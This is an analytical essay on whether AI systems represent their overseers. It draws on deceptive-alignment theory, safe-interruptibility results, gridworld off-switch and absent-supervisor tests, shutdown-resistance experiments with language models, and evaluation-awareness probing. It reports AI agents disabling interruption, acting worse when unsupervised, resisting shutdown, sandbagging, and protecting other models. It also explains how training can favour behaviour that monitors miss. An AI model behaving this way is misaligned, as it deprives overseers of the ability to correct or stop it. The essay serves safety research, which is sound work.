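The best case for modeling the interferer is concealment, because success then depends directly on what the interferer believes. Frith and Metzinger describe experiments on cooperation in which people punished free riders, but not those they thought were following the experimenter's instructions, even though the consequences were the same. Anyone who wants to avoid punishment in such an experiment has a reason to influence what others believe about her intentions. Among the Mopan Maya of Central America, by contrast, punishment depends on how much damage an offender did, and offenders seldom plead that they didn't mean it, so she would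 do better there to limit the damage.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analyze a form of concealment that they call deceptive alignment. Training adjusts a neural network until it scores well on some objective. They consider a network that has come to search for good actions itself, guided by an objective of its own that may differ from the one used in training. Such a network might score well during training only to avoid being changed, and pursue its own objective later. They propose that three conditions are necessary:

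- Its objective extends beyond the next update to its parameters, so that it matters to the network what its later versions will do.
- It can model the fact that training is selecting it to achieve a particular objective, and it has some model of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end eventually, because training will stop or because of something it does.

In one example, a network moves around a small grid for five episodes, and only the first two are training. The training objective is to reach corner A, while the network's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If the network goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and to B afterward, it reaches B three times.

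In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that a network can meet the second condition by modeling only the selection pressure, without modeling whatever is doing the selecting or even inferring that it exists. In the grid, it would be enough to represent that going to B in an early episode leads to going to A in all later ones. They suggest that a network could learn this like any other regularity in its environment. They also describe more extreme cases in which a network tries to manipulate its programmers or plan around them, since programmers can shut it down or decide not to deploy it. Those cases would require it to represent much more about people. Even on this account of deception, how much the network has to represent depends on what it is trying to prevent.

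### Selection in place of a model

Some living things hide from observers without modeling even the pressure. A moth whose wings look like bark is well concealed from birds. Its coloring closely fits the birds' eyesight because, for many generations, birds ate the moths they noticed. The moth doesn't need to represent birds or what they can see.

Antibiotic resistance is closer to the case of the overseer, since people are deliberately trying to stop something and keep changing their methods. Some bacteria make an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. When doctors switch to a different drug, they kill most of the bacteria, but any that survive multiply. Over the years the population may become resistant to one drug after another. No bacterium represents a doctor, a prescription or the purpose of a hospital, even though the process can look like a contest between two planners.

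In both cases, a process outside the organism fitted it to its opponent. Hubinger and colleagues make a related distinction using plants and bottle caps. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search. In their view, most organisms follow rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance. Moths and bacteria don't meet the conditions for deceptive alignment, but they are evidence that concealment and resistance can arise without those conditions.

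Training could have the same effect on a network. Suppose a monitor catches one kind of rule-breaking 90% of the time and another kind only 10%. After each round, training discards every variant of the network that the monitor caught and copies the rest. Each round multiplies the ratio of the second kind to the first by nine. Even if the first kind is a million times as common at the start, the second outnumbers it by nearly five to one after seven rounds. The surviving variants are good at escaping the monitor, but none of them needs to contain information about monitors that it could use for another purpose. Most training adjusts the weights of a single network instead of selecting from a population, but it too favors whatever the monitor misses if it penalizes only the rule-breaking that the monitor catches.

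This explanation works only if training includes many encounters with the monitor, getting caught leads to an adjustment rather than the end of the project, and the monitor stays much the same afterward. A habit fitted to one monitor may fail against another. Selection stops once the weights are fixed, so if the network then copes with a new kind of monitor at the first attempt, it must be using something more general than a habit fitted to the old one. This could be a model of the new monitor, or a broad rule that happens to work against both.

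It is also hard to explain by selection why a network would behave well throughout training and change at the right moment afterward, because training can't reward a change that happens only once training is over. Hubinger and colleagues think a network would be unlikely to discover by exploration that the threat of modification can disappear. It would have to work this out by reasoning, or start with some expectation that the threat might not last.

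But a network's behavior can change after training without any deception. In another of their examples, a network learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. If it has actually learned to seek red things, it will behave perfectly until it meets a maze with blue doors and red furniture, where it will head for the furniture. Its record would look like a deceptive network's, although it had concealed nothing and had no model of anyone.

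An inspector could test whether a network represents its overseer's beliefs by changing only what the overseer knows. In one trial, the network receives information that the overseer has already read a certain log, and in another, that she hasn't. A network with a fixed habit of hiding the log would hide it in both trials. If the network hid the log only when she hadn't read it, even when the information came in forms absent from its training, the inspector would have good evidence that it keeps track of her beliefs.

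## What AI systems that avoid interruption represent

Four kinds of evidence can suggest that a system represents its overseer, though each can mislead. The system's behavior may depend on a fact about the overseer, as when a network hides a log only from an overseer who hasn't read it. Researchers can also read the reasoning a system writes out before it acts, decode information from its internal activity, or alter that activity and see whether the behavior changes.

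| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Behavior changes with a fact about the overseer | The system may respond to a cue that usually accompanies the fact |
| The system's written reasoning mentions her | The reasoning may not affect the action, and a system can take account of her without writing about it |
| A decoder can read the fact from internal activity | The system may not use the information, or the decoder may rely on something correlated with it |
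| Altering that activity changes the behavior | The alteration may disturb other things too |

### Learning to avoid interruption from reward alone

The earliest experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. It needs no information about the person, because her interventions affect it only by lowering that average.

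Whether an agent learns this depends on its learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. When a step earns reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, they move the estimate toward different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there.

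Suppose the person interrupts the robot by forcing it to take the action "stop", which earns nothing, instead of "carry". Without discounting, Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 1 however often she intervenes, because "carry" is still the best action there. Sarsa assigns it a value of 0.5, because half the time the robot's next action is "stop". Since sorting is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot keeps going outside and the Sarsa robot stays inside.

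Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning ends up acting as if nobody would interrupt it again, and that Sarsa in general does not. They fix Sarsa by having it learn from an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one forced on it. The proofs assume that the agent can reach every state from every other and that interruptions leave it enough freedom to explore. They also treat an interruption as a change to the agent's action. If the robot chose "carry" and somebody instead lifted it off the ground, Q-learning would learn that carrying fails half the time, and it too would value the trip at 0.5.

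Researchers often wanted agents to stay ignorant of interruptions. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), agents should learn how their environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions. Riedl and Harrison's *Enter the Matrix* (2017) goes further and proposes making an interrupted agent believe that it is still acting and earning reward. Orseau and Armstrong point out, however, that an agent switched off at two every night should prepare its work for the interruption without resisting it, which requires it to represent when the interruption will come.

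### The off-switch and the absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test of whether an agent avoids interruption. The agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. The short route passes through a cell that, half the time, holds the agent in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. A longer route takes the agent over a button that disables the interruption.

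*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, gives scores of 42 for the short route and 38 for the long one when there is no interruption. An interrupted episode scores −100, so the short route averages 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29. An agent that averages over all episodes, including interrupted ones, will therefore prefer the button by a wide margin.

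Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the policy it follows, learned to use the button to avoid interruption. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions. In the story behind the task, the interruptions keep the agent from colliding with warehouse workers, but no workers appear in the grid, and neither agent had any information about an interferer.

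Rainbow's indifference to interruption depended on which move the program recorded. An interruption replaces the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", which leads nowhere. To stay indifferent, Rainbow has to record the wasted step under "up". If it recorded the step under "left", it would learn that moving left often fails.

In another task, a supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent can see whether one is there. The agent loses 30 points for crossing a certain cell when the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. Both agents learned to take this shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. Their behavior did depend on a fact about an overseer, but the "supervisor" was only a marker that predicted a penalty, and any other marker that predicted it equally well would have had the same effect.

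Leike and colleagues also included an opponent that models the agent, predicting which of two boxes it will open and putting a reward in the other. A2C, which had no memory, learned to choose at random. It did nearly as well as a memoryless agent can, without representing the opponent.

These tasks are still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models on both the off-switch and absent supervisor tasks. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives its agents the layout of the grid and the effects of each action but doesn't mention safety. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about off-switches and the people who use them, so they may use knowledge about interferers that the task doesn't provide. This makes their behavior harder to interpret than A2C's.

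### Shutdown tests with language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave thirteen language models a list of math problems. Partway through, the models were told that continuing would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even at the expense of its task lowered its rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%.

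Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each condition:

| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that complying takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
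| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

These rates are not comparable with Schlatter's, because Google DeepMind counted any delay as a failure even if the model then complied. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work in other settings.

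According to Jordan News' *Study Reveals Some AI Models Resist Shutdown*, Palisade suggested that a "survival behavior" might partly explain the resistance, since models resisted more often when told that they would never run again. But if self-preservation were the main cause, Gemini would probably have resisted being wiped or being shut down after finishing its task, and it did neither. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports research in which models tried to prevent the shutdown of other models, which concern for their own survival would not directly explain.

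Task completion explains Gemini's results better, because a shutdown is an obstacle only while there are problems left to solve. Google DeepMind attributes the behavior more to ambiguous instructions, since the user had asked for both the answers and the shutdown without indicating which mattered more. A commenter objected that a clear instruction may outweigh the model's reason for avoiding shutdown without removing it. These two explanations are hard to separate, because removing the ambiguity also means instructing the model to give up the task. Google DeepMind accepts that the model could also have a mild preference for self-preservation.

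Thorstad gives further reasons not to generalize. The tests involved no significant harm, they covered a single task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model.

The explanations differ in what a model would have to represent. A model must represent what shutdown does to it if it is preserving itself, or what shutdown does to the task if it is trying to finish the task, but neither requires it to represent a person. The explanation that the instructions were ambiguous comes closer, because a model that tries to work out which instruction the user would put first is representing the user's aim. But nobody in these tests was choosing actions in response to the model, so it had no reason to predict an overseer's next step.

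Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply at once. When it was instructed to comply, that share rose to 89%, but the number of runs with this reasoning fell from about 310 to about 140 because Gemini failed to comply at once in far fewer runs. The higher share is therefore not good evidence that Gemini became more suspicious.

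In an earlier scenario described by Thorstad, Claude 4 received fictional emails from which it could infer that a particular supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and its response used other facts about that supervisor. This is good evidence that a language model can use information about a particular overseer when given it. It is weaker evidence about real overseers, because later models recognized such scenarios as tests. Anthropic gave that as its reason for not reporting full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an expanded set of these scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

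### Whether models represent being tested

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. To look for it inside the model, they usually train a linear probe. They record the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, on both kinds of prompt and find a direction along which the two sets differ. The probe then scores a new prompt by where its activations fall along that direction. The usual measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

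Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish evaluation prompts from other prompts, and reached an AUROC of 0.829. A classifier that used only prompt length reached 0.584. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found scores above 0.7 in all six open models they tested. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, fine-tuning strengthened a distinction that was already present.

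But tests also look different from ordinary requests, and a probe may detect only that difference. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated purpose from format by adding two groups of prompts: users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and test items that read like conversation. One probe was trained in the usual way, on only benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and another was trained on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

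| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |
| Users' requests | 0% | 0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognize a format. The other probe looks much better, but all the conversational test items came from one dataset, so it may have learned to recognize that dataset.

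*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) asked 37 open models directly whether a transcript came from a test. The best model scored 0.714, while people scored 0.819. On prompts that separated purpose from format, the best score fell to 0.622.

Researchers test whether a direction affects behavior by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations while it generates text. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on purpose on a test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with individual features from a tool that splits activations into interpretable parts recovered up to 25%. One of the more effective features, labeled as representing Japanese emoticons, recovered about 22%, so a change in behavior after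 steering is weak evidence that a feature's label is right. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

Heidari and colleagues found that steering models toward "test" made them more likely to say they were in a test, raising a judge's score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale. But without steering, a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, and the correlation was never stronger than 0.19.

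Similarly, a model may recognize a test without acting on it. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0%. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Perhaps the models were more cautious in both cases because the prompt suggested that the answer mattered, not because they thought they were being observed.

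Developers' own reports are similarly mixed. In the system card published with Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on behavior so far. When Anthropic suppressed such representations in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This might mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. Anthropic also offers another reading, that wondering about a test is part of how the model recognizes misuse, and that it would do so in real use too.

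A model's written reasoning leaves out much of what its activations suggest. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that activations clearly suggested awareness of a test in 6.8% of turns in the test conversations, while the model wrote about it in only 0.3%. Anyone who read only the output would have missed the signs of awareness in about 96% of those turns. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model not mentioning a test is not evidence that it is unaware of one.

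Written reasoning also does not always affect what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on their answers.

### A test is not a person

A model can represent that it is being tested without representing who is running the test. Heidari and colleagues built their probe from pairs of prompts that mention either "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". Such a probe can at most detect which kind of person the model represents. It cannot show whether the model distinguishes one evaluator from another, or represents what an evaluator wants or will do next.

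Models sometimes attribute aims to the test itself. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, one model had to decide whether to pour a substance in a hazardous task. It reasoned that it might be right to refuse, then wrote that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. The model was reasoning about what would count as success, and "the eval" need not stand for anyone in particular. Even if a model writes about a person's aims, its beliefs may not last. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a language model's beliefs change easily when the prompt changes, and that models often take a description of a situation as a role to play.

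A researcher could look for a representation of a particular overseer in a language model much as an inspector would test the three-state machine. She would keep the format of the prompts fixed, vary only who is on duty, and try to decode from the model's internal activity which overseer it expects. She would then alter that activity and see whether the model's plans change. The memory experiments in ForkWorld did something close to the decoding step, but with versions of a grid instead of people. The probe studies above looked only at the difference between tests and ordinary use.

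### Ignorance of overseers and inability to resist them

According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), evaluations are the main evidence in safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a system is safe to deploy. A developer could cite a low score for knowledge of overseers as evidence that a system could not resist them. The grid experiments show that this inference is invalid, because A2C disabled the interruption without any information about an overseer. A test of such knowledge would have given both A2C and Rainbow a score of zero, although only A2C avoided interruption.

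A low score may also understate what a model knows. Llama's score fell from 58.6% to 15.6% when researchers told it to do badly, and a model trying to hide what it knew about its overseers could produce the same result. Linear probes can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, and reading only its output misses whatever it doesn't write down. Decoding and steering make such mistakes less likely, but only if researchers look for the right thing. A probe for "this is a test" could find nothing in a model that had detailed information about the person with access to its power supply.

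The inference is more reasonable for resistance that depends on knowing the overseer. Like the homeostat, A2C learned from repeated failures, so it could not have learned to avoid a permanent shutdown on the first attempt. If several independent methods found no information about an overseer in a system, it probably could not tailor a deception to her or prepare for an unfamiliar countermeasure. It might still resist her by persisting at its task, or through habits that training had selected because a monitor missed them.

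Knowledge does not imply resistance either. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs in which it had been told that it would be wiped and replaced. A clearer instruction changed its behavior most. Similarly, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low instead of very low because of how models behaved in incidents during cybersecurity tests, not because of a new measurement of what they knew about people.

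An inspector could have predicted A2C's behavior better by looking at its training. Interruptions reduced its reward, its updates included the lost reward, and it had an action that prevented interruptions. For a language model, an inspector would check whether training ever penalized it for stopping when told to, and then test it with interruptions that differ from those in training.
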